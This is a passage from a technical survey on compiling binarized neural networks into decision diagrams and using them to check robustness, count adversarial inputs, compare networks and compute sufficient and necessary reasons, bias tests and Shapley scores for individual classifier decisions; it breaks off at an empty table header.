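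In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon measured the same growth on step-activation networks with one hidden layer and one output neuron. The compiler replaces signals with functions, as in the gate-by-gate method, but produces an OBDD. The table gives average times in seconds.

| What varies | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
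| Inputs, with 10 hidden neurons | 0.018 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 102.5 | 2,693 |
| Hidden neurons, with 15 inputs | 0.80 | 3.39 | 18.4 | 115.3 | 956.8 |

From 15 inputs upwards, each additional input nearly doubles the compilation time. In the lower row, the time grows about 1,200-fold between 5 and 25 hidden neurons. This is more surprising, because a reduced OBDD over 15 inputs has at most 4,349 nodes, however many hidden neurons the network has. The output neuron's real-valued weights probably explain much of the growth. The worst-case size of that neuron's diagram rises from 11 nodes with 5 hidden neurons to 16,369 with 25, and the compiler has to combine diagrams over the network's inputs for each of those nodes.

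### Restricting the region

The usual remedy is to compile the network only for a Hamming ball of radius r around one image. The first i inputs can then differ from the image in at most r places, which leaves far fewer than 2^i possible settings.

Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on balls around ten images, one of each digit. The table compares two of the networks, using averages over the images.

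| Radius | 100:100:10, seconds | 100:100:10, nodes | 784:30:50:50:50:10, seconds | 784:30:50:50:50:10, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 5,295 | 5.5 | 3,128 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 106,754 | 5.7 | 22,120 |
| 4 | 653 | 1.6 million | 6.6 | 86,413 |
| 5 | 17,399 (one timeout) | 16.2 million | 11.6 | 556,774 |
| 6 | out of memory on all ten | none | 238 | 2.9 million |

The network on the right is much easier to compile at every radius from 3 upwards, although it has almost eight times as many inputs and three more hidden layers. At radius 6, its ball contains about 3.2 · 10^14 images, compared with about 1.3 billion for the other network. Its first layer, however, has only 30 neurons instead of 100.

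Width is probably only part of the explanation. Changing six inputs moves a neuron's count of agreements by at most six. On random inputs, the count typically varies by about 14 for a neuron with 784 inputs, but only by about 5 for one with 100. In the larger network, more neurons are therefore too far from their thresholds for their outputs to change inside the ball, so the diagram does not have to track them.

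Comparing networks with the same number of inputs is a fairer test of width. In the later experiments, BNNQuanalyst running on one core took more than eight hours on six of ten images for a 784:100:10 network at radius 4, and averaged 11,203 seconds on the other four. It averaged 74 seconds for a network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which has twice as many hidden neurons.

Extra layers had no consistent effect on BDD4BNN's running time. With 100 inputs, 50 neurons in the first hidden layer and radius 4, it took 109 seconds with one hidden layer, 45 seconds with a second layer of 20 neurons, and 101 seconds with two further layers of 30. Widening the single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons raised the time from 109 to 653 seconds.

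The weights matter as well. A 100:50:20:10 network trained on digits took 95 seconds at radius 4, and one with the same layers trained on pictures of clothing took 615 seconds.

A narrow first layer did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. The 784:30:50:50:50:10 network reached 88% on the test images, the one with four layers of 50 reached 87%, and the 784:100:10 network reached 85%. Designers who plan to compile a network could therefore use more layers instead of wider ones, at least at this scale. All three accuracies are low for MNIST, where ordinary networks reach about 99%.

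However, each diagram covers only small changes to one image. Six changed pixels are less than 1% of the image's 784, and every new image needs its own diagram.

### Coarser weights

For step-activation networks, the diagram has to track a running weighted sum for each neuron instead of a count. With real weights, each of the 2^i settings of the first i inputs may give a different sum. If the weights are integers no larger than w in absolute value, the sum takes at most wi + 1 values, so a level has at most (wi + 1)^m nodes for m neurons. Dropping one decimal digit from the weights of ten neurons can lower this limit by a factor of up to 10^10, but, as with single neurons, the diagram is then exact only for the truncated network. Weights of +1 and −1 are the coarsest choice that still uses every input.

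### Compilable networks beside a large one

Brassart and Simon leave the large network uncompiled and train several small "approximation networks" alongside it. Each network outputs 1 or 0 for the same yes/no question, and the model returns the maximum. If an approximation network outputs 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the large network computes, so compiling that small network is enough to understand the decision.

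If a small network wrongly outputs 1, the large network cannot correct the error. Brassart and Simon therefore penalize false positives more heavily in training than missed positives, which the large network can still detect. If the penalty is too high, the small networks almost never output 1. On a diabetes dataset, a penalty of 25 produced a model that put almost every case into class 0.

They tested the design on four tables of personal data, with the features converted to bits. The table below gives results for models with three approximation networks, which they trained before the large network. "Coverage" is the share of positive cases recognized by the model that are also recognized by the small networks. "Wrong 1s" is the share of negative cases to which a small network gives a 1.

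| Dataset | Binary features | Coverage | Wrong 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 113 | 97% | 28% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 18 | 87% | 36% |
| Titanic (survival) | 16 | 95% | 23% |
| Diabetes | 29 | 97% | 26% |

With a single approximation network, coverage was between 75% and 94%. These figures concern only positive decisions. The combined model outputs 0 only if every network does, including the large one, so the compiled networks cannot explain or guarantee any negative decision. Someone refused a loan by such a model would get no guarantee, though rejected applicants are the most likely to ask for a reason. The combined models also had F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, up to 0.03 below those of an ordinary neural network. Brassart and Simon's summary of their result as formal analysis of over 94% of decisions without a loss of accuracy therefore needs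 qualifying on both coverage and accuracy.

Brassart and Simon call a covered decision "verifiable", meaning that a program could prove properties of the small network that made it. Covered decisions can still be wrong, and they include the wrong 1s, whose rates are high. Suppose someone proves that a small network ignores a person's gender. If this network outputs 1 for an applicant, it also outputs 1 for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, and so does the whole model. The proof does not apply to decisions that only the large network makes.

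The proof also requires compiling the small network, and Brassart and Simon report neither the sizes of their approximation networks nor any compiled diagrams. In their timing experiment, a network with 25 inputs and 10 hidden neurons took 45 minutes to compile. If the time kept doubling with each input, a network of that width would take about 12 hours with 29 features and would be infeasible to compile with the 113 features of the Adult dataset. Smaller approximation networks or coarser weights might make compilation feasible for Adult, but would probably reduce coverage.

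## Checking properties on the compiled network

A program can use a network's compiled diagram to answer questions about the network without running it again. In the table, s is the number of nodes in the diagram, and all diagrams in a query share one variable order.

| Question | What the query needs | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any violating input exist? | diagrams of the decision and of the forbidden case | conjoin them and see whether only leaf 0 remains | product of the two sizes |
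| How many inputs in a region get each label? | one diagram per class | one counting pass per class | proportional to s |
| How few flips change this decision? | one input and the diagram | one pass that keeps the smallest number of flips | proportional to s |
| How far can an image change before more than a given share of labels change? | the image, the share, and class diagrams for a ball of radius r | count the inputs at each distance | proportional to s·r |
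| Does an input matter at all? | the diagram | look for a node that tests it | proportional to s |
| Does an input push the output one way only? | the diagram | compare the functions for its two values | at most about s² |
| Do two networks agree everywhere? | two diagrams | compare them node by node | proportional to s |
| How many flips does an average input need? | the diagram | build a series of functions and count each | exponential in the worst case |

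### Finding and counting violations

To check a property, the user describes the inputs that would violate it. Suppose the example network must never output 1 when x1 and x2 are both 0. Conjoining its diagram with "¬x1 and ¬x2" gives leaf 0, so no violation exists. If the result were any other diagram, each path to leaf 1 would give a violating input.

BDD4BNN needs no further conjunction to check local robustness, because each of its class diagrams already covers only the inputs in the chosen ball. The network is robust in the ball if the diagram of every wrong class consists only of the leaf 0.

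Counting takes one pass from the leaves upwards. The program computes the share of inputs that lead from each node to leaf 1. This share is 1 for leaf 1, 0 for leaf 0, and the average of the two children's shares for a decision node. In the example, nodes D, E and F get 1/2, B gets 3/4, C gets 1/4 and the starting node gets 1/2, which is 8 of 16 inputs. Skipped variables need no correction because they do not change the share.

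The number of adversarial inputs is the number of inputs in the ball minus the number that the network assigns to the image's own class. Zhang and colleagues report that the second count took an average of 4.56 seconds on one core for diagrams with about 870,000 nodes, and under 0.01 seconds for diagrams with about 2,300.

An image's "own class" can mean its true digit, as in BDD4BNN, or the label that the network gives the unchanged image, as in its successor BNNQuanalyst. If the network misclassifies the image, the first definition counts the image itself as adversarial, along with every neighbor that gets the same wrong label. For the 100:50:20:10 network and radius 2, an average of 45% of the inputs were adversarial in the 2021 BDD4BNN experiments and 18% in the 2023 BNNQuanalyst experiments. The two experiments used different numbers of images, but the network misclassified six of the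 ten images in 2021, so the definition probably explains much of the gap.

### Which wrong labels occur

Zhang and colleagues note that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable while mistaking a tree for a car is not. They call a network t-target-robust in a region if no input there is wrongly labeled t. A program can check this using only the diagram for class t, and counting the diagram's solutions shows how often the error occurs.

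The table shows some of the results for the 100:50:20:10 network.

| Digit shown | Correct label, radius 2 | Most common wrong label, radius 2 | Correct label, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | 99.97% |
| 6 | 100% | none | 97.9% |
| 9 | 80.9% | 4 (9.1%) | 68.0% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 5 (59.6%) | 49.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 3 (93.5%) | 12.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 3 (79.3%) | 0.08% |

The network misclassifies the unmodified images of 8, 5 and 1. Around these images, the share of correct labels rises with the radius, because a larger ball contains more inputs on the correct side of the decision boundary.

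The 784:30:50:50:50:10 network did much better. A ball of radius 4 contains 15.7 billion images, and for eight of the ten digits the network labels every image in the ball correctly. Around the 1, it labels 17.6% of the images as 2 and the rest correctly. Around the 5, which it misclassifies, it labels about 70% of the images as 3 and 721,872 as 1. The images labeled 1 are about 1 in 22,000, so a small random sample would probably miss them. None of them are within radius 2, where the network is target-robust against the label 1.

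Zhang and colleagues also fixed every pixel of an image except the 28 in the top row, which could take any values. This region has 2^28 (about 268 million) images, and each query took under a minute. For the image of a 1, 24% of the top-row settings changed the label to 2. The top row of an MNIST image is normally blank, so these decisions depended on pixels that carry no information about the digit.

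### The fewest flips that change a decision

Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a decision as the Hamming distance from the input to the nearest input with the other label. They compute it with a recurrence from a 2018 paper by Shih, Choi and Darwiche. Suppose the network outputs 1 on the input. Each node then gets a number d, the fewest flips among the remaining variables that lead from the node to leaf 0:

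d(node) = min(d(child for the input's value), 1 + d(other child))

For an input with output 1, leaf 0 has d = 0 and leaf 1 has d = ∞. For an input with output 0, the two values swap. Variables that a path skips add nothing to d, since they can keep their values. The table gives d for three inputs of the example network, whose diagram starts at node A.

| Node | Variable | Input 1111 | Input 1100 | Input 1101 |
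|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | x4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | x3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A (start) | x1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Inputs 1111 and 1100 need two flips, and the other six inputs with output 1 need only one. Retracing the choices from the starting node also shows which bits to flip. For 1111, one solution is to flip x1 and x2, which gives 0011.

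A similar pass works on any decomposable circuit and finds the nearest input on which the circuit is true. A literal has value 0 if it agrees with the given input and 1 if it does not, and-gates add the values of their children, and or-gates take the smallest. The circuit must represent the inputs with the other label, which for an SDD only requires a negation.

When the diagrams cover only a Hamming ball, the one for the image's own class is 0 everywhere outside the ball, so its nearest leaf 0 may only mark the edge of the ball. The program should instead search the diagrams of the other classes for leaf 1. If it finds none, the label does not change anywhere in the ball.

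Without a diagram, a SAT solver can test whether any input within distance k has the other label. Shi and colleagues suggest a binary search over k, which takes about eight runs for a 256-pixel image.

### The largest safe distance

Zhang and colleagues also search for the largest radius at which at most a fraction ε of the images in the ball get a different label. If ε is 0, this radius is one less than the smallest number of flips that changes the decision, so a single pass is enough when the compiled ball contains an image with a different label. If ε is larger, the program has to count the changed labels at every radius.

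BDD4BNN does this by shrinking or enlarging the ball one step at a time. A single pass can cover every radius up to that of the compiled ball if each node stores a list of counts, one for each distance from the image. The program computes a node's list by shifting the list of the child that requires a flip by one place and adding the other child's list. For each skipped variable, it adds the list to a copy shifted by one place.

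In the example network, the input 0100 has output 1. At distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from it, 1 of 1, 1 of 4, 4 of 6, 1 of 4 and 1 of 1 inputs also have output 1, counting 0100 itself at distance 0. The share of inputs with a different label is therefore 0% within radius 0, 60% within radius 1, 45% within radius 2, 53% within radius 3 and 50% within radius 4.

BDD4BNN searched for safe distances on four networks, using ten images per network and ε values of 0 and 3%. Each search started at radius 3. It solved 74 of the 80 cases within its time and memory limits. In the other six, it had reached radii of 4 to 6 when it stopped. However, in 28 of the 74 solved cases, no radius is safe simply because the network misclassifies the unchanged image.

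Allowing a few errors sometimes changed the safe distance a lot. For the 100:100:50:10 network and the image of a 2, it was 1 with no errors allowed and 4 with up to 3% allowed. The search took 37.5 seconds in the first case and almost four hours in the second.

For the 784:30:50:50:50:10 network, eight of the ten images had a safe distance of exactly 6 at both thresholds. Eight images are unlikely to all go from no errors at radius 6 to an error rate above 3% at radius 7. The search probably stopped at 6, so the true distances may be larger.

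BNNQuanalyst solved 73 of the 80 cases in a repeat of the experiment that used 39 workers, took the predicted label as the reference and replaced the 784:30:50:50:50:10 network with another.

### Inputs that do nothing or push one way

To find unused inputs, a program lists the variables that no node of the reduced OBDD tests.

The output is monotone in an input if turning that input on never changes the output from 1 to 0, or never changes it from 0 to 1. For example, a higher income should never cause a bank to refuse a loan. To test whether the output is monotone in x, the program sets x to 0 and to 1 in the diagram and checks whether one of the resulting functions implies the other. In the example network, setting x1 to 0 leaves "x2 and (x3 = x4)", and setting it to 1 leaves "x2 or (x3 = x4)". The first implies the second, so turning x1 on never changes the output from 1 to 0.

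Turning on the input x3 changes the output from 1 to 0 on 0100 and from 0 to 1 on 0101. A single neuron cannot behave like this, since each of its inputs has one weight with a fixed sign. In this network, the two hidden neurons have opposite weights on x3.

Shi and colleagues ran this test on their network for the digits 0 and 1 and found that most pixels can influence the label in only one direction. They also computed how often each pixel is white among all the images the network labels as a 1, which takes time proportional to the size of the SDD. Pixels in the middle were somewhat more likely to be white.

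### Do two networks agree everywhere?

Two networks compute the same function if their reduced diagrams match node for node. If the diagrams differ, a program can combine them with "exclusive or", which is true where they disagree, and count the inputs that make the result true. With several classes, the program does this for each class and counts every disagreement twice, once for each of the two classes predicted.

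Changing the bias of h1 in the example network from −1 to −1.9 leaves the network's diagram the same, because the neuron still needs three agreeing inputs. With a bias of −2.1, h1 needs all four inputs to agree, and the network's output changes on 1011 and 0111. Comparing diagrams in this way could also show on how many inputs the output changes when a network's weights are truncated, if both versions are small enough to compile.

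### One witness or a count

A single example can settle several of these questions. One adversarial input proves that a network is not robust, one input on which two networks differ proves that they are not equivalent, and one pair of inputs that differ only in x but produce different outputs proves that x matters. These questions are in NP or coNP, and a SAT solver can search for the example.

Counting is needed to find the number of adversarial inputs, their distribution over the classes, the safe distance for ε above 0 and the average robustness. A single example cannot show, for instance, that 3% of a ball is adversarial.

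Shi and colleagues reduce counting the solutions of a CNF formula to computing average robustness, which proves that computing the average is hard. They conjoin an arbitrary CNF formula with a new variable z. Flipping z alone turns any solution of the new formula into a non-solution, so each solution has a robustness of 1. The sum of these robustness values is the number of solutions of the original formula. Any method for computing the average could therefore also count solutions.

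Average robustness is harder to compute even on an OBDD, where counting takes as little time as finding an example, because it also requires a long series of conjunctions.

### Average robustness over all inputs

One way to compute the average would be to run the flip recurrence on every input, but a 256-pixel image has 2^256 possible inputs. Shi and colleagues instead define functions h1, h2, h3 and so on, where hk is true on the inputs with output 1 that need at least k flips. These functions have nothing to do with the hidden neurons of the example network. The first, h1, is the network's own function f. Each later function keeps only the inputs that stay inside the previous function after any single flip:

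hk = the conjunction, over all variables x, of (hk−1 with x set to 1) and (hk−1 with x set to 0)

For the example network, the parts of h2 are:

- x1 gives "x2 and (x3 = x4)".
- x2 gives "x1 and (x3 = x4)".
- x3 and x4 each give "x1 and x2".

Their conjunction is "x1 and x2 and (x3 = x4)", which is true only on 1111 and 1100. Any input in h3 would have to stay in h2 when x1 changes, but none does, so h3 is false and the process stops.

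Shi and colleagues next isolate the inputs that need exactly k flips, as "hk and not hk+1", and multiply each count by k. Six inputs need one flip and two inputs need two flips, so the sum is 6 + 4 = 10. Adding the counts of h1 and h2 gives the same result, 8 + 2 = 10, because an input that needs k flips satisfies exactly k of the functions. Adding the counts directly avoids one conjunction per round.

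The same procedure on the negated function handles the inputs with output 0. Of these, 0001 and 0010 need two flips and the other six need one, for a total of 10 again. The average over all 16 inputs is 20/16 = 1.25.

The last function that is not false also gives the maximum robustness, and its solutions are the most robust inputs. In the example, the maximum is 2.

With n variables, each round takes up to 2n − 1 conjunctions. The filter networks for USPS digits use at most 169 pixels, so checking a maximum of 27 flips takes up to about 9,100 conjunctions for one of the two labels. As in compilation, the results can grow from one conjunction to the next, and Shi and colleagues note that the whole sequence may take exponential time. This query may therefore not finish even when the compiled network is small.

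If an estimate is good enough, a program can avoid the conjunctions by drawing random images and averaging the fewest flips each one needs. When no image needs more than 27 flips, the average over 10,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.13.

### Random images and real digits

Shi and colleagues compared the two USPS networks that distinguish 1 from 2 and differ only in their random seed.

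| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average flips, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum flips | 27 | 13 |
| Average flips, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but the first network needs more than three times as many flips, averaged over all images. Shi and colleagues conclude that the first network is preferable because it should better resist noise and deliberate changes.

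However, almost all of the 2^256 images are random patterns that look nothing like a digit, and a network can get a high average just by giving nearly all of them the same label. For example, a network that gave one label to a single pattern of its 169 pixels and the other label to all other patterns would be useless, but its average would be about 85 flips.

The first network's labels are lopsided in this way, because an average of 11.77 is possible only if at least 95% of all images get the same label. A function that outputs 1 when more than half of 169 pixels are white has an average of about 5.7 flips. A theorem that Harper proved in 1966 about sets of binary strings implies that no function of 169 pixels that gives each label to half of the images has a higher average. The second network's average of 3.62 is compatible with an even split.

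Real digits are much closer to the decision boundary. On the test images, the first network's average falls from 11.77 to 4.47 flips and the second's from 3.62 to 2.61. The first network is still more robust, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. For another pair of networks, the order could be reversed, so anyone choosing between networks should compare them on real images. This also takes less computation, since it needs one pass through the diagram per image and no conjunctions.

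Even the average over test images does not show the weakest cases. The second network classifies almost 97% of the test images correctly, but Shi and colleagues found a 1 and a 2 among them whose predicted label changes when a single pixel flips.

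## Explaining a single decision from the compiled network

When a network rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know which facts in the application led to the rejection and what would have changed the outcome. Counts of violations and average robustness do not show this, because they describe many inputs at once. Questions about a single decision also have exact definitions, and most can be answered in a few passes through the compiled network.

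### Sufficient reasons

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same output whatever the other values are, provided no smaller part of the set does so. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had introduced the idea two years earlier as the "PI-explanation", named after prime implicants, the minimal conditions that make a logical formula true.

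The example network outputs 1 on 1101, and the only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. As long as both are 1, the output is 1 for any values of x3 and x4. Both are needed because changing x1 gives 0101 and changing x2 gives 1001, and the network outputs 0 on each. The input 1111 has three sufficient reasons: {x1, x2}, {x1, x3, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. The last two exist because x3 and x4 are equal in this input, so fixing them along with either x1 or x2 is enough to keep the output at 1.

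To find one sufficient reason, a program starts with all the feature values and tries to drop them one at a time. For each attempt, it goes through the OBDD, following one edge at features it has kept and both edges at features it has dropped. If no path reaches the leaf for the other label, the feature stays dropped. Otherwise, the program restores it and never needs to try it again, because dropping more features only allows more inputs, so n features take n passes. On a d-DNNF, the program can instead count the solutions that agree with the kept values and check that there are 2^m of them, where m is the number of dropped features.

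The result depends on the order in which the program tries to drop variables. On the input 1111, a program that tries x1 first can drop it but must keep the rest, so it returns {x2, x3, x4}. A program that starts with x4 returns {x1, x2}.

### All the reasons in one circuit

The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For 1111 it is

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3 and x4) or (x2 and x3 and x4).

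Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason for a decision, which is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, without listing them. They start from a decision-DNNF, such as an OBDD, in which each node that tests x represents "(x and P) or (¬x and Q)", where P and Q are the functions of its two children. The consensus step adds "P and Q" as a third part. This leaves the function unchanged, because any input that satisfies both P and Q already satisfies one of the other two parts. The filtering step then replaces every literal that is false on the given input with "false". For a decision with output 0, the method uses the negated diagram.

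The table applies both steps to the six nodes of the example's OBDD, from the bottom up.

| Node | Tests | Result for 1111 | Result for 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | x4 | false | false |
| E | x4 | x4 | x4 |
| D | x3 | x3 and x4 | false |
| C | x2 | x2 and x3 and x4 | false |
| B | x2 | x2 or (x3 and x4) | x2 |
| A (start) | x1 | the three reasons above | x1 and x2 |

Without the consensus step, node A would give only one of the three reasons for 1111, "x1 and x2". Both steps take time proportional to the size of the diagram.

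The resulting circuit is monotone, meaning that each feature appears in it only with the value it has in the input. Testing whether a set of feature values guarantees the decision therefore takes one evaluation of the circuit, with those literals set to true and all others set to false. The circuit usually isn't decomposable, however, so the one-pass count does not work on it.

SDDs need a slightly different method. Darwiche describes circuits whose or-gates join parts without shared variables, and on these a program can filter without the consensus step. Negating an SDD and then swapping its gates and literals gives such a circuit for the original function. A CNF over the network's inputs also qualifies. For the example network, one such CNF has the clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or x3 or ¬x4", "x1 or ¬x3 or x4", "x2 or x3 or ¬x4" and "x2 or ¬x3 or x4". Deleting the literals that are false on 1111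 leaves

(x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3) and (x2 or x4),

which is the complete reason again. The CNF must not contain auxiliary variables, and without them it can have millions of clauses.

### What would have changed the decision

For two-valued features, Darwiche's necessary reasons, also called contrastive explanations, are the minimal sets of features whose flipping changes the decision. They are the minimal clauses that follow from the complete reason, and for 1111 they are the five pairs in the last formula. For example, flipping x1 and x3 gives 0101, on which the network outputs 0. For 1101, the necessary reasons are {x1} and {x2}, since flipping either feature alone changes the decision. The size of the smallest necessary reason equals the flip distance from the previous section.

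Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every necessary reason. If they shared none, flipping all the features in the necessary reason would change the decision, but the sufficient reason would still hold and so the decision would have to stay the same, which is a contradiction.

Darwiche and Hirth instead use "necessary reason" to mean a decision's only sufficient reason. In their sense, {x1, x2} is the necessary reason for 1101, and 1111 has none.

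They also give a precise meaning to statements of the form "the decision would stay the same even if A, because B". The program changes the features in A, computes the complete reason for the new input, and checks that it contains only the set B. For the input 1111, the output would still be 1 even if x3 were 0, because x1 and x2 are 1.

When a network has more than two classes, the user must also choose which new decision the explanation should aim for. Suppose a bank's classifier grants a large loan, grants a small loan or refuses. For a customer who was granted a small loan, some changes would lead to a refusal, which is of no use to them. To find the changes that lead to a large loan, Darwiche merges the other two classes into one and computes the necessary reasons for the merged decision. Similarly, a program that looks for changes that turn a 5 into a 3 treats the nine digits other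 than 3 as one class.

### Protected features

Protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, should not influence a decision. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

A program can test whether a decision is biased by evaluating its complete reason once, with the unprotected literals set to true and the protected ones set to false. The decision is biased if the result is false. On an OBDD, the program can also fix the unprotected features, let the protected ones vary, and look for a path to the other label.

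Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the definition with a college admissions classifier in which the protected feature is whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. Scott does, and he also passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, and has applied before. The classifier admits him, but all four sufficient reasons include his hometown, so the decision is biased. Robin differs from Scott only in being a first-time applicant. Two of the five sufficient reasons for admitting Robin do not include the hometown, so this decision is unbiased.

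The other three reasons do include the hometown, which proves that the classifier makes a biased decision on some other applicant. If the hometown never affected the decision once the rest of a reason held, the reason would not be minimal. A classifier can also be biased when no sufficient reason for a particular decision includes a protected feature. If x4 is protected in the example network, the only sufficient reason for 1101 does not contain it, but the network still classifies 0111 and 0110 differently. To show that the whole network is unbiased, a program has to check that no node of the reduced OBDD tests x4.

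The definition covers only the features on the protected list. A network that uses a postcode closely correlated with a person's ethnicity, without using ethnicity itself, satisfies the definition.

### What stays hard after compilation

A decision can have far too many sufficient reasons to list. Suppose a strict neuron has 784 inputs and fires when at least 392 of them agree with their weights. If all 784 agree, any 392 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are about 3 · 10^234 sufficient reasons. The complete reason is the neuron's own cardinality constraint, which fits in a grid of 154,056 nodes. Darwiche and Ji make the general point in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) that the complete reason can be compact even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons.

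Counting the sufficient reasons for a decision is also hard. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) cites a proof that determining whether a decision has a given number of them is NP-hard, even for monotone functions.

People usually want a short explanation, but finding the shortest sufficient reason can be hard even on a small OBDD. Darwiche's survey lists a hardness result for ordinary decision trees. For OBDDs, a reduction from vertex cover shows that the problem is hard. Vertex cover is the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge in a graph.

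A graph with n vertices and m edges defines a Boolean function with one input per vertex. The function outputs 0 when the two endpoints of some edge are 0 and all other vertices are 1, and it outputs 1 otherwise. Its OBDD has at most m·n nodes in any variable order, because at most m partial inputs per level can still lead to 0. On the all-1s input, a set of features guarantees the output 1 exactly when it contains an endpoint of every edge. A shortest sufficient reason for that output is therefore a smallest vertex cover of the graph.

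Compilation still makes it easier to find a short reason. Checking whether a proposed set of input values guarantees the decision takes one pass over an OBDD, so the search is in NP. Each check would be a satisfiability problem on the original network. The smallest necessary reason can be found in one pass over the diagram.

### Sufficient reasons without compiling

The method that drops one feature at a time also works with a SAT solver. The solver gets the network's clauses, the values of the kept features and the condition that the output differs from the original. If no solution exists, the kept features guarantee the decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published this kind of method in 2019, calling the results "abductive explanations". Darwiche's survey lists later versions for random forests and boosted trees. Some of these use MaxSAT solvers, which search for the best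 solution.

Finding one explanation takes up to n runs, or 256 for a 16 × 16 image. A binary search takes fewer runs if the reason is short. The program lists the features and finds the shortest prefix of the list that guarantees the decision. The last feature in that prefix must belong to the reason, so the program keeps it, discards everything after it, and repeats the search on the features before it. With 256 pixels, finding each feature in the reason takes about nine runs, so a three-pixel reason would take roughly 30 to 40.

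The runs also differ in difficulty. At the start almost all features are fixed, so the solver has little to search, but the last runs may leave nearly the whole image free.

The SDD that Shi and colleagues compiled for the digits 0 and 1 has 28,735 edges. Making 256 passes over it visits about 7.4 million edges, which takes a computer well under a second. But a solver can also explain decisions of networks that nobody has managed to compile, such as the 64:10:10 network, whose compilation over the full input space timed out.

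### Three white pixels that settle a digit

Shi and colleagues took one correctly classified 0 and one correctly classified 1 from the test images and computed the shortest sufficient reason for each. For the 0, it is three white pixels. Any image with these three pixels white is labeled 0, regardless of the other 253 pixels. Such images make up an eighth of all 2^256 possible images. For the 1, the reason is three patches of black pixels to the left and right and two white pixels in the center.

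Shi and colleagues then kept the three white pixels and painted the rest so that the image looks like a 1, and the network still labeled it 0. They also made an image that looks like a 0 but gets the label 1. Other pairs of digits gave similar results. They conclude that the network finds groups of pixels that separate the training images well, rather than learning the conceptual difference between the digits.

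The network is right on 98.74% of the test images, so the three pixels are a good clue on ordinary handwriting. But a sufficient reason describes the network's rule over all possible images, and this example shows that the rule can make no sense to a person even when the classifier is accurate on the images it usually receives.

### Restricting the inputs

One objection to sufficient reasons is that they have to hold even for inputs that will never occur. As with average robustness, nearly all of these images are random patterns, and a person who asks why the network classified this image as a 0 may not care about them.

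For the 784:50:50:50:50:10 network, Zhang and colleagues restricted the input region to images that differ from one image of a 1 only in the 28 pixels of the top row. They computed one sufficient reason for the images in this region that the network mislabels as 2, and one for those it mislabels as 5. Each reason lists values for some of the top-row pixels that force the wrong label, whatever the other pixels in the row are.

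They also wrongly infer from the set's minimality that changing any one of the listed pixels would change the label. Minimality means only that the remaining pixels no longer guarantee the label. For example, {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason on 1111, but changing x1 gives 0111, on which the network still outputs 1. Flipping a single feature is certain to change the label only if that feature occurs in every sufficient reason.

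Zhang and colleagues also compute what they call essential features, the values shared by all inputs in a region that get a certain label. In the ball of radius 1 around 0100, the example network outputs 1 on 0100 and 1100, so the essential features for output 1 are x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 0. It outputs 0 on 0000, 0110 and 0101, which share only x1 = 0. But 0100 also has x1 = 0, and its output is 1. Essential features are therefore necessary for a label within the region but may not be sufficient. To find them, a program sets each feature to each value in the class diagram and checks whether any solution remains. Zhang and colleagues computed essential features for the same image of a 1, with radius 4, for the images mislabeled as 2 and for those mislabeled as 5.

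A region can also be too small to explain anything. The example network outputs 1 on every input within distance 1 of 1111, so no features need to be fixed to guarantee the decision in that region, and the sufficient reason is empty.

Another option is to exclude impossible inputs with a logical constraint. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) defines a reason as a minimal set of values that guarantees the decision on all inputs that satisfy the constraint. Suppose x3 and x4 are always equal in practice. On the remaining inputs, the example network computes "x1 or x2", and the sufficient reasons for 1111 become {x1} and {x2}. In general, every reason computed without the constraint contains a reason computed with it, which can be much shorter.

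Accounting for a constraint takes only one more operation on a compiled network. The program combines the network's diagram with the constraint's to represent "the network outputs 1, or the constraint fails", then computes the reasons from the result. The new diagram can be as large as the product of the two diagrams' sizes, but it usually stays small for simple constraints.

Constraints are easy to write for tables of personal data, where a person cannot be both under 18 and over 65. A formula for "looks like a handwritten digit" is much harder to write. Even a good formula would not fix the digit example, because constraints can only shorten reasons, and the image painted to look like a 1 might well satisfy the formula.

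A reason can also be probabilistic. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's anchors are sets of feature values that make the decision highly likely when the other features vary according to some distribution. For the input 1111, fixing only x1 = 1 gives output 1 with probability 3/4 if the other bits are random. If the features are independent, one counting pass over the compiled network computes this probability exactly.

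### Shapley scores

A sufficient reason does not rank features by importance. Shapley scores do, by giving each feature a number. They come from game theory, where they divide a shared profit among players. For a given input, let v(S) be the probability that the output is 1 when the features in S keep their values and the others are random. The score of a feature F is its average contribution to this probability:

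the sum, over all sets S without F, of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S with F) − v(S)).

The weights amount to fixing the features one by one in a random order and averaging the change in probability when F's turn comes. The scores of all features add up to the difference between the output on this input and the average output. For the example network, with every bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, they are:

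| Feature | Score on 1111 | Score on 1101 |
|---|---|---|
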